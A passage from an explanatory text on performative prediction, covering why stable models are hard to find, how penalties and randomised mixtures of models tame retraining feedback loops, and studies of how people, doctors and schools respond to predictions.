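If retraining fails, a stable model may still exist, and an engineer could look for it another way. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once ρ is just above 1, no method is likely to find one quickly in every case, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

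They proved that finding a stable model is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, although finding it may take a very long time. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in a game such that no player would gain by changing only their own. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if the players can randomise. The proof that one exists uses a fixed-point theorem, as the 1954 proofs about public forecasts did, and gives no quick way to find it. A fast method for finding stable models would also be a fast method for finding Nash equilibria in all games, which researchers have sought for decades without success. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, but few computer scientists expect one.

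A stable model resembles a Nash equilibrium because the model is the best response to the data and the data are the population's response to the model. The proof uses this resemblance to disguise a hard problem as a retraining loop. Let T be a rule that turns one set of parameters into another, chosen so that its fixed point is hard to find. Imagine a population whose data, when model θ is in use, all lie at the point

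(1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

where λ is a small positive number. With squared error, the best fit to these data is the same point, so each retraining moves the model a fraction λ of the way from θ to T(θ). The model stays where it is only if θ = T(θ). Anyone who could find the stable model could therefore find the fixed point of T.

The data in this construction mostly copy the model, so ρ is only slightly above 1. However, a small λ also means that retraining barely moves a model that is far from the solution. Such a model looks almost stable, so the problem is hard only if the engineer wants a precise answer. With squared error and data that shift linearly, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem is hard for ρ up to 1 + (tolerance / 0.0147). The tolerance is the largest improvement that refitting may still appear to offer, judged by the slope of the loss. If it is 0.001, the hard cases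 have ρ no higher than about 1.07.

Finding the stable model can be hard even with squared error and linear shifts if each parameter has to stay between 0 and 1. If the parameters could take any value, it would only require solving a set of linear equations. With the limits, each parameter may end up at the lower limit, at the upper limit or in between, so 20 parameters have 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Anagnostides and colleagues extend the hardness result to parameters confined to other convex regions, such as a ball, although that proof needs nonlinear shifts.

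Fast methods do exist when ρ is only slightly above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues give one that works if ρ exceeds 1 by no more than roughly the fourth power of the tolerance, which is 0.0001 for a tolerance of 0.1. A 2025 algorithm by Diakonikolas works if ρ exceeds 1 by up to about the tolerance itself, but it slows down much more as the tolerance shrinks.

They also prove a limit that doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD. Suppose the engineer can learn about the population only by deploying a model and seeing which model best fits the resulting data. In the worst case, the number of deployments needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters, no matter how the engineer chooses which models to deploy.

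These results concern the worst case. They don't show that a particular bank's retraining will fail, and real borrowers may respond much more simply than the populations in the proofs. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether finding a stable model is hard in the usual form of strategic classification, where applicants change their features to get a better decision, though they suspect it may be easier. They prove that it is hard when the bank also sets the cost of gaming, for example through audits and penalties. Aiming for the best model instead of a stable one doesn't avoid the problem, because even a search that changes one applicant's label at a time until no single change helps can be intractable.

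An engineer whose retraining loop doesn't converge therefore can't count on a better general-purpose search to find a stable model. The alternatives are to use some knowledge of how people respond to the model, or to accept something weaker than a single stable model.

### Damping the loop with a penalty

Hardt takes the first approach and assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. For example, a video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If the platform predicts f, the average watch time is s + bf, where the stable signal s reflects the video itself and b is the feedback coefficient.

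The platform retrains by minimising (f − y)² + δf², where y is the observed watch time and δ sets the size of a penalty on large predictions. If the average watch time of a video is m, the slope of the average loss is 2(f − m) + 2δf, which is zero at f = m/(1 + δ). Under the current prediction fₜ, m is s + bfₜ, so the next prediction is

fₜ₊₁ = (s + bfₜ)/(1 + δ).

This formula also holds however the platform changes which videos people watch, as long as every kind of video keeps appearing in the data, because each video's best prediction depends only on its own average.

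With s = 1 and a first prediction of 0, retraining goes as follows.

| b | δ | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 | Runs away |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.875, 1.156 | Settles at 2 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75 | Swings ever wider |
| −1.5 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.125, 0.406 | Settles at 0.286 |

The fixed point is s/(1 + δ − b), and each round multiplies the distance to it by b/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from any starting point if 1 + δ > |b|. When b is 1.5 or −1.5, any penalty δ above 0.5 is enough. Hardt notes that setting δ to 2b works for positive feedback of any strength.

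Adding such a penalty is called regularization, and engineers normally use it to stop a model from fitting accidental patterns in a small sample. Here it reduces how much the model changes with each retraining, which would be necessary even with unlimited data.

The damper also makes the predictions wrong. With b = 1.5 and δ = 1, the platform predicts 2 and the average watch time is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4. Whenever a penalised loop like this settles, the outcome is (1 + δ) times the prediction. A platform that only has to rank videos can still use these predictions, because they put the videos in the right order. A video with a signal of 2 gets a prediction of 4, and one with a signal of 1 gets a prediction of 2.

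If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale all its predictions after each retraining so that their squares add up to 1. Suppose two videos have signals of 0.8 and 0.6, b is 1.5, and the platform starts by predicting 0.6 for the better video and 0.8 for the other. After one round the predictions are 0.69 and 0.73, and after two they are 0.73 and 0.68, which is the right order. Hardt proves that the proportions between the predictions converge to those of the signals for any positive b, unless the starting predictions are proportional to the signals with every sign flipped. Convergence is slower when b is larger.

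Hardt's closing example is a click that depends 90 per cent on how the platform ranks an item and 10 per cent on the item's quality. Hardt concludes that retraining will eventually settle on quality. If the outcome is 0.1 times the quality plus 0.9 times the prediction, b is 0.9 and the loop settles without any penalty, but slowly. An item of quality 1 that starts with a prediction of 0 needs 11 rounds to overtake an item of quality 0.5 that starts with a prediction of 1.

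### Measuring the feedback from two retrainings

The same formula lets an engineer work out b from three successive models. Subtracting one round from the next removes the stable signal:

fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁ = (b/(1 + δ))(fₜ₊₁ − fₜ).

In the damped example with b = 1.5, the first three predictions are 0, 0.5 and 0.875. The changes between them are 0.5 and 0.375, so the second is 0.75 times the first. Multiplying 0.75 by 1 + δ, which is 2, gives b = 1.5. The first retraining then gives the signal, s = 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 0 = 1. These calculations work even if the loop never settles.

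Once the engineer knows b and s, they can also calculate the stable prediction for the original loss, which has no penalty. It is s/(1 − b), which is −2 in this example. The stable prediction is negative even though the signal is positive, and this reversal happens whenever b is above 1. If b is exactly 1, there is no stable prediction.

The reversal ranks better videos lower. Suppose people would watch a video for one minute more than average, but the model predicts two minutes less than average. The platform hides the video, which cuts its watch time by three minutes, so people watch it for two minutes less than average, as predicted. A better video, which people would watch for two minutes more than average, gets a prediction of four minutes less than average. Yet these predictions have no systematic error, and if the random variation in watch time doesn't depend on the model, they are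 performatively optimal as well as stable.

Hardt suggests that an engineer could stop after two retrainings and jump to the stable point. If b is below 1, this saves many rounds. If b is above 1, the platform would do better to rank videos by the recovered signal, and ordinary retraining would move the model away from the stable point, since each round would multiply any small error by b.

### Curved responses, limited data and weak signals

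The linear response is the strongest of Hardt's assumptions. The theory also covers some curved responses. For example, the prediction may linearly shift the log-odds of a click (the logarithm of the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click). Retraining with the usual loss for probabilities then follows the same linear rule on the log-odds scale. But Hardt proves this without the penalty, so b still has to lie between −1 and 1 for retraining to settle. For other curves, the engineer has to know the shape in advance and choose a loss that matches it.

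This analysis doesn't cover a response that jumps. In the earlier example, where the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, a penalty of δ = 1.5 still stops the endless alternation, because retraining from 0 moves the prediction to 1/2.5 = 0.4, where it stays. But the outcome is then always 1, so every forecast misses by 0.6, whereas a constant forecast of ½ would miss by 0.5.

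Feedback may also be stronger for some items than for others. Hardt shows that each item's prediction then converges separately, to s/(1 + δ − b) with its own s and b, and this can change the ranking. Suppose video A has a signal of 1 and b = 1.5, while video B has a signal of 1.5 and b = 0.5. With δ = 1, the prediction is 2 for A and 1 for B, so the worse video ranks first because it benefits more from promotion. With δ = 4, the predictions are 0.286 for A and 0.333 for B, so the better video ranks first. The heavier penalty gives a fairer ranking here, although the predictions are even further from the real watch times.

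The stable prediction can be poor even when the average outcome changes linearly with the prediction and feedback is weak. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) compares cases where the model shifts only the average outcome with cases where it also changes the spread. Suppose that predicting θ gives outcomes with an average of 1 + 0.5θ and a standard deviation of 1 + 0.5θ. Retraining settles at θ = 2, where the average and standard deviation are both 2 and the expected squared error is 4. Predicting 0 would make both the average and the standard deviation 1, so the expected squared error would be 2. Retraining can't find this better prediction because the data at θ = 2 don't show that a lower prediction would make outcomes less variable.

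Hardt's basic formula also assumes unlimited data. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) treats each real retraining as the ideal step plus a sampling error. Its remedy is to discard the early models and average the later ones, so that the errors partly cancel. The remedy works only if the ideal steps already converge. An undamped loop with b = 1.5 doesn't converge, and it would magnify the sampling errors too.

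Hardt has a separate result for a model that learns from one case at a time, taking a small gradient step on the squared error after each case. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the cases are varied enough, the model converges whenever δ is greater than b − 1, so a negative b needs no penalty. With b = −1.5, s = 1 and no penalty, moving halfway to the latest best fit each time gives predictions of 0, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.406, which settle at the true outcome of 0.4. For a self-negating forecast such as predicted traffic, smaller steps are therefore better than a penalty, because they stop the swings without distorting the answer. If b is 1.5, half-sized steps don't help, because the predictions still grow without limit.

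Estimating b from two retrainings is sensitive to noise, especially late in the process. With b = 1.5 and δ = 1, an error of 0.01 in the third prediction changes the estimate of b from 1.5 to 1.54. After ten more rounds, the successive changes are only 0.028 and 0.021, and the same error gives an estimate of 2.21. An engineer should therefore measure the feedback while the model's predictions are still changing quickly, or make a large deliberate change.

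Collecting more data won't help if the people it comes from react differently from the people the model makes predictions about. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app that learns from its existing users and makes predictions about potential ones, when both groups react to the predictions. In the worst case, the existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false. The app's data would then suggest a positive b, although b is negative in the wider population.

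The last assumption is that the signal, s, is not zero. If it is zero, the penalised predictions shrink to zero. If the platform rescales the predictions instead, its initial ranking never changes, because feedback is the only influence on the outcome. Even a nonzero signal doesn't necessarily reflect quality, because it includes everything about the item that affects the outcome independently of the model, such as a misleading title that attracts clicks at any position on the page.

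The signal may also drift because of outside changes like those Lee and Zrnic study. Hardt shows that the effect of a damped loop's starting point still fades, and that the loop settles if the signal and the feedback eventually do. But drift makes the estimate of b inaccurate. If s rises from 1 to 1.2 between the two retrainings, the predictions are 0, 0.5 and 0.975, and the formula gives b = 1.9 instead of 1.5.

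### Is a heavy penalty harmful?

Hardt regards regularization as the natural way to control feedback, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that increasing regularization until ρ is below 1 can be destructive and may eliminate "the meaningful equilibria".

They give no example, but the bank run shows how this could happen. There R(ŷ) = 2ŷ − 0.5, capped at 0 and 1, and forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 all come true. A penalty of δ = 1.5 divides each new forecast by 2.5, which reduces the steepest slope from 2 to 0.8. Retraining from a forecast of 1 now gives 0.4, then 0.12, then 0, which is the only remaining equilibrium. That is the right equilibrium for a bank, but if the same curve described how many shops would accept a new payment system, the penalty would have removed the outcome in which all of them do.

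Hardt's linear model has at most one stable prediction, and the engineer can recover it by multiplying the penalised prediction by (1 + δ − b)/(1 − b). On the bank's curve, a forecast that has settled at 0 gives no information about the equilibrium at 1. The warning therefore applies most to strongly curved responses with several equilibria, and Hardt's argument is strongest for rankings on platforms where feedback is roughly linear. A lender that needs actual probabilities shouldn't rely on a heavy penalty whether the response is linear or curved, because with δ = 1, borrowers who default 20 per cent of the time would get a prediction of 10 per cent.

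### Choosing among several models at random

Another option is to replace the single model with a random mixture, which is a set of models with a probability for each. A mixture is stable in the same sense as a sequence of models, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that, as long as the loss is bounded and convex, a mixture can be made as close to stable as the engineer likes, however people respond.

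In the example where the outcome jumps at ½, choosing between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 by coin toss is almost stable. The outcome is 1 after a forecast of 0.49 and 0 after 0.51, so the squared error is 0.26 either way. The best single forecast for those data is 0.5, with an error of 0.25, so switching to it would appear to reduce the error by only 0.01.

The proof uses algorithms that have "no regret". Regret is the total loss of the models an algorithm chose, minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero for every sequence of data. This holds even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the data, so it also holds when the data are people's response to the model. After many rounds, the engineer can pick one of the past models at random for each new use, and this mixture is stable to within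 the average regret.

Ordinary gradient descent has no regret if the loss is convex, and retraining on all the data collected so far has no regret if the loss is strongly convex. In the jumping example, retraining on all past outcomes instead of only the latest one gives forecasts of 1, 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.429, which approach ½. The outcomes still alternate, but each new one moves the forecast less. In this example, the mixture also approaches the performative optimum.

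The result covers several firms that affect the same people, such as competing navigation apps. An earlier theorem required the squares of the firms' ρ values to add up to less than 1. Five apps with ρ = 0.5 would each settle alone, but together they do not meet that condition because their squares add up to 1.25. If every firm uses a no-regret algorithm, the combined record of their models forms a stable mixture, however many firms there are.

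This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because a stable mixture is a weaker requirement than a stable model. Similarly, in game theory, Nash equilibria are hard to find, but fast methods can find a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players' moves may be linked and no player would gain by committing to one fixed move in advance.

An engineer who refits on data from a stable mixture has no reason to replace it with any single model, which ends the cycle of retraining. Individual predictions may still be inaccurate, and the mixture may still have a high performative risk. A school system using one would also have to maintain several models and draw one at random, so two identical pupils could get different predictions, and only one of them might get help. The theory also assumes that people respond to each model as they would if it were the only one in use. A navigation service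 that gave different models to different drivers at the same time would break this assumption, because all the drivers share the same roads. To satisfy it, the service would have to switch all drivers from one model to another at random times.

Finding the mixture can take many releases. For a general convex loss, the number the no-regret method needs grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method needs roughly d·log(1/error) releases for a model with d parameters. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, a model with 10 parameters and a permitted error of 0.01 needs about 46 releases, compared with 10,000 for the no-regret method.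 For an error of 0.0001, the figures are 92 and 100 million.

The method works by elimination:

1. Deploy a model from the middle of the range of possible parameters and collect a batch of cases.
2. Estimate the slope of the loss on those cases, and discard the part of the range on the uphill side.
3. Repeat until the remaining range is very small.
4. Choose probabilities for the models already deployed so that no single model would do noticeably better. This step is pure calculation and needs no more deployments.

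With one parameter, this means halving the range each time. In the jumping example, deploying 0.5 gives an outcome of 0, so the engineer discards everything above 0.5. Deploying 0.25 gives an outcome of 1, so the engineer discards everything below 0.25. The next models are 0.375 and 0.4375, and the seventh is 0.492. An about equal mixture of 0.5 and 0.492 is stable to within 0.004, and each further deployment roughly halves that gap.

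Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better when the permitted error is small compared with 1/d. The dependence on d seriously limits the new method for large models. With a million parameters and an error of 0.01, the formula gives about 4.6 million deployments, while the no-regret method needs 10,000 because its rate doesn't depend directly on d. The number of cases the new method needs is on the order of d divided by the square of the error. For the model with 10 parameters, that is 100,000 cases, though a strongly convex loss reduces this to about 1,000.

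The randomness is unnecessary when influence is weak. If ρ is at most 1 and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture that this method finds gives a single stable model. This works even when ρ is exactly 1, where no earlier method had a guarantee with limited data. When ρ is 0.99, ordinary retraining can take 459 rounds to remove 99 per cent of the initial distance to the stable model, whereas the number of deployments in the new method doesn't grow as ρ approaches 1.

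The guarantee can fail when the loss isn't convex. Farina and Perdomo give an example with predictions between 0 and 1 in which the outcome always equals the prediction and the loss is 1 − (y − f)², which is lowest when the prediction is far from the outcome. Whatever mixture the engineer deploys, some single model would have done better on the resulting data by at least 0.25, so no mixture is close to stable. Few engineers would choose such a loss, but the convexity condition generally rules out neural networks too, so the guarantee doesn't cover the models behind most large platforms.

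## How people respond to predictions about themselves

A prediction about a person can change the outcome in two ways. The person may read it and act differently, or an official, doctor or lender may read it and treat the person differently. The mathematics represents both with a single response function, but the size and direction of the response depend on what these people do.

### Reading a prediction about oneself

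Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether people change their behaviour just because they think an AI has predicted it. They ran four online studies with 1,305 participants, based on a thought experiment called Newcomb's paradox. Participants take either two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. They are told that an AI has already predicted their choice. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted they would take both. Participants know this rule and that the contents can no longer change, but they don't know the prediction.

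Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B contains. But someone who trusts the AI may reason that it has probably predicted their choice correctly, so they will get $3 if they take only Box B and $1 if they take both. Philosophers call the first argument causal reasoning and the second evidential reasoning. The AI's predictions were fake, so any effect came from what participants believed about the AI.

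In Study 1, with 200 participants, 41 per cent took only Box B when they thought an AI had filled it, compared with 26 per cent when they thought a random wheel had. The difference was larger in Study 2, with 601 participants. There, 15.3 per cent took only Box B, giving up the sure dollar, when a random generator filled the box, compared with 45 per cent when the instructions mentioned an AI. Some participants first exchanged messages with a chatbot that profiled their personality and then told them it knew what they would do. Of these, 42 per cent took only Box B, so the chat made no significant difference.

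Naito and Shirado calculate that, compared with everyone taking both boxes, these choices cut earnings in the AI groups by 10.7 per cent if Box B was always full and by 42.9 per cent if it was always empty. The AI caused only part of this loss, because some people also gave up the dollar when a random device filled the box.

The reason for the AI's effect is less clear. In Study 2, participants guessed that it would predict their choice correctly about 62 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, under evidential reasoning, Box B alone is worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 and both boxes are worth $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14. Box B alone becomes the better choice only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, so a participant with the average belief should have taken both boxes under either kind of reasoning. Those who took only Box B didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than the others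 did. Naito and Shirado suggest that these participants felt more bound to act as they had expected to, but the researchers inferred this tendency from the choices and did not measure it separately. Some participants may also have misunderstood the game. One expected the AI to predict the cautious choice of both boxes and took only Box B to do the opposite, but Box B would have been empty if the AI had made that prediction.

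Study 4 repeated the game over five rounds with 201 participants, who learned after each round what the AI had predicted. For 100 of them, it always predicted "only Box B", and for the other 101 it always predicted "both". Behaviour in the first group stayed about the same. In the second group, the share who took only Box B kept falling, reaching 30.6 per cent in the last round. Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, so someone who saw only these figures might think the AI was improving, although its predictions never changed.

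These figures give a rough estimate of the feedback coefficient, b. In the last round, about 69 per cent of participants took both boxes if the AI always predicted they would, and about 51 per cent did so if it always predicted the opposite. Switching the prediction changed that share by about 18 percentage points, so b was about 0.18, far below the value of 1 at which a self-fulfilling loop keeps growing.

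Some of that response may have had little to do with trust in the AI. In the second group Box B was always empty, so participants could earn money only by taking Box A as well, and some may have noticed this. Participants' average belief in the AI's accuracy stayed at about 57.6 per cent throughout, which also suggests that they were learning about the boxes rather than coming to trust the AI more.

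### Learning an AI's bias

People can also pick up an AI's errors and repeat them in their own judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a small bias from people to an AI and back to other people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53.1 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified the groups as "more sad" 65.3 per cent of the time.

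New participants then judged each face before seeing the network's answer, so they could not simply copy it. They answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before working with the network, 56.3 per cent on average while working with it, and 61.4 per cent in the last of six blocks. When Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with human participants, the bias did not grow significantly at either stage.

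The network increased the bias about fivefold, from 3.1 to 15.3 percentage points, and people had picked up about three-quarters of the network's bias by the last block. Together, these steps multiplied the original bias by about 3.7. If the same ratios applied in a second round, the next network would classify every group as sad. But Glickman and Sharot didn't test a second round, and neither ratio is fixed.

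How much the network amplified the bias depended on how noisy its training data were. The participants' answers were right only 63 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained the network on correct answers with a 3-point bias towards "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it classified every group as sad. With mostly correct answers, the network would pass the bias on unchanged and people would absorb only part of it, so the bias would shrink with each round of the loop.

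In one experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right, and an algorithm overestimated it by about 25 percentage points. After 30 trials, the participants' own estimates had shifted by about 2 points, and in a longer follow-up the average shift was 5 points. An accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally large.

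A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85 per cent of the time. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose white men 32.4 per cent of the time before viewing the generated pictures and 38.2 per cent afterwards. People who viewed abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. The study did not test how long the effect lasts.

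### When a doctor acts on the prediction

A patient's survival can depend on a prediction that the patient never sees. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines models that doctors use to decide whom to treat. Hospitals often judge such models by discrimination, or how well they separate patients who survive from those who die. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died. Ties count as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

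"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" uses radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer as its main example. A hospital wants to spare patients the side effects of treatment that won't help, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who would benefit most. They die sooner than they would have with treatment, which makes the model even better at distinguishing patients who die sooner from those who live longer.

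In an invented example, a hospital has two groups of 100 patients. When it treats everyone, 40 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second survive, and a model predicts these rates. The hospital then withholds treatment from anyone whose predicted survival is below 50 per cent, and survival in the first group falls to 20 per cent.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment withheld below 50% |
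|---|---|---|
| Survivors in the first group | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Survivors in the second group | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Gap between the groups | 30 points | 50 points |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The model appears to discriminate better, while 20 more patients in the first group die.

A calibration check would find a problem, because the model predicts 40 per cent survival for the first group and only 20 per cent survive. But the usual remedy, retraining the model on recent data, would make it predict 20 per cent. The hospital would go on withholding treatment, and the prediction would keep coming true. The retrained model is both performatively stable and performatively optimal. Its expected squared error is 0.185, compared with 0.225 for the original model when everyone was treated. The error is lower because withholding treatment makes deaths easier to predict, so choosing the model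 with the lowest performative risk would not protect these patients.

A different cutoff could produce two stable predictions. If the hospital withheld treatment only when the forecast was below 35 per cent, a forecast of 40 per cent would lead to treatment and come true, while a forecast of 20 per cent would lead to no treatment and also come true. If the first model was slightly too pessimistic and predicted 30 per cent, the hospital would withhold treatment, and retraining would lower the forecast to 20 per cent, where it would stay.

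But better discrimination doesn't always mean harm. Suppose the hospital had treated nobody, with survival rates of 40 and 70 per cent in the two groups, and now gives a scarce treatment to the second group, whose survival rises to 85 per cent. The gap widens from 30 to 45 points, but no patient is worse off. A helpful model can also look worse, as with the hospital readmission scores, so a hospital that judged models only by AUC might drop one that was saving lives.

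Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC indicates harm and when it indicates benefit. This depends on whether the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and on whether the model now directs treatment to patients with a good or a poor outlook. Their results assume that the model divides patients into two groups and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions, so the researchers recommend the method only for checking past deployments and prefer randomised trials for new models.

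They also prove that under the same assumptions, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no useful difference to treatment. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or the treatment doesn't affect the patients whose care has changed. A hospital that took unchanged calibration as proof of success would therefore approve a model that hadn't helped its patients.

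In an illustration from *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), doctors offer a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10 per cent. A model predicts a 9 per cent chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get the machine and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a zero chance for such patients. Even if the machine later improved enough to save them, the data wouldn't show it, because none of them would be receiving it.

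Real patients' records can't show how many people died because of a prediction that they wouldn't recover, but experts can estimate it. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* examined 2,391 people who were comatose after their hearts had been restarted, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. A panel of 38 experts reviewed these deaths and judged that 913 of the patients, or 63.8 per cent, had had some chance of recovery. These judgments are opinions about what would have happened, and the predictions came from doctors, not AI. Still, a model trained on these records would learn that all 1,431 patients died, without learning which of them might have recovered.

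*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This could help as long as some doctors still treat patients despite a poor prediction, because otherwise the model would have no recent data on how such patients do when treated.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Some predictions have very little effect, even when many people see them. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil and their school to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It then labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. About 11 per cent of pupils were labelled high risk, which was meant to bring them extra help and so make the prediction less likely to come true.

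The Wisconsin study by Perdomo and colleagues covers about 215,000 pupils whose graduation results are known. The system sorted them well by risk. Nearly 97 per cent of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk group. These rates don't show whether the warnings helped, because pupils in the high-risk group were more likely to drop out anyway.

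To separate the label's effect from the pupils' existing risk, the researchers used a method called regression discontinuity, comparing pupils on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Pupils whose scores differ by a fraction of a point should be nearly alike apart from their labels, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates can be attributed to the label. The comparison included 1,888 pupils close to the cutoff, in districts that had used the system.

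The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6), and the move from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. Farina and Perdomo cite a jump at the cutoff, but these data are only weak evidence for it.

If the true effect were 4.8 points for everyone with a high-risk label, the labels would still raise the state's graduation rate by only about half a point, because 11 per cent of pupils received one. In a year group of 65,000, that is about 340 more graduates. This would matter to those pupils but would barely change the data the state used to train later models.

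The loop was also slow. The state trained a new model every year, but it could use pupils' results only after they finished school. The model for 2020–21, for example, was trained on data from pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Even a strong response to one year's warnings would have taken about five years to affect a new model.

The scores were too pessimistic. For pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80 per cent, the system predicted about 35 per cent if they were white and about 60 per cent if they were non-white. Effective help could explain part of the 45-point gap for white pupils, but the gap is far larger than any effect the study found, so most of it must have another cause. Because the system underestimated white pupils by more, a school that helped pupils in order of predicted risk would have helped white pupils before non-white pupils who were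 equally at risk.

About two-thirds of districts logged in to see the scores each year, so districts not looking at them can explain only part of the weak result, and the main estimate already excludes districts that never logged in. It is harder to establish what schools did after seeing the scores, because, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes, the state didn't prescribe how schools should act on them and kept no systematic record of what they did.

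More accurate predictions might not have helped much either. Perdomo and colleagues built a simpler model that used only facts about schools and districts, and compared it with one that also used data on individual pupils. Among the 11 per cent of pupils each model rated most at risk, the graduation rate was 68 per cent for the simpler model and 61 per cent for the other. Help that raises the graduation rate by 5 percentage points could work equally well in either group, since both have plenty of room to improve. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is a shortage of help that reliably works, not difficulty finding the pupils who need it.

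### What determines the response

The effect of a prediction depends on how often it changes what somebody does and how much that action changes the outcome. Suppose a high-risk label raises pupils' chance of graduating by 5 percentage points on average. Every labelled pupil might be getting help that raises their chance by 5 points, or a third of them might be getting help that raises it by 15. The state needs to improve the help in the first case and give it to more pupils in the second. Without records of the help given, the state can't tell from the average effect which case applies.

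Trust affects how often people act on advice. Glickman and Sharot showed this by changing only what participants were told about the source of an answer. When an AI's answer differed from theirs, participants changed their own 32.7 per cent of the time if they knew it came from an AI, but only 16.8 per cent of the time if they thought it came from another person. The label had a similar effect when the answers came from people. Participants changed their own 31.8 per cent of the time when those answers were labelled as AI and 11.3 per cent when they were labelled as human.

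People don't always give an AI's prediction more weight than a person's, though. In Naito and Shirado's Study 3, 303 participants considered everyday versions of the box game, such as whether to turn down a job interview because another employer might have predicted that they would attend it. They gave up the extra option in 26.7 per cent of cases when an AI made the prediction, 36.6 per cent when a human expert did, and 10.6 per cent when there was no prediction. Participants seem to have trusted an AI more than a stranger doing the same task, but less than an expert.

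Trusting a prediction doesn't change the outcome if the reader can't do anything useful in response. A doctor who believes a prediction can withdraw life support the same day, whereas a school counsellor who believes a dropout warning may have little to offer. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* similarly distinguishes between whether people use a prediction and whether using it affects the outcome. It also points out that a prediction can affect how an outcome comes about without changing the outcome. For example, a patient who would have died anyway may die because doctors withdrew treatment. The prediction made no difference to survival, but the doctors can't learn whether treatment would have worked.

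The direction of the response depends on who receives the action and whether it helps them.

| Who receives the action | The action helps | The action harms |
|---|---|---|
| People with a poor predicted outcome | Self-negating: tutoring for pupils at risk of dropping out | Self-fulfilling: higher interest for risky borrowers |
| People with a good predicted outcome | Self-fulfilling: scarce treatment for patients likely to survive | Self-negating: needless surgery for patients likely to recover |

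The surgery example shows that a self-negating prediction isn't necessarily a good one, since it makes healthier patients worse off.

One prediction can also have opposing effects. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin objected that the words "high risk" target students of color and don't motivate them to graduate. If a label brought tutoring that raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 8 percentage points, but also discouraged the pupil enough to lower it by 3, the net gain would be 5. The Wisconsin estimate would combine both effects, so a small average response could hide a larger benefit that the state might get by offering the same help without the label.

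## Rankings and recommendations that create the popularity they measure

Wisconsin could record whether each pupil graduated, regardless of the label the pupil had received. A video platform's data are much less complete, because it records what visitors did with the videos it displayed but not what they would have done with the others. Such data are selective, since the system's earlier choices determine which cases it can learn from. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they reject, as do police forces with streets they don't patrol.

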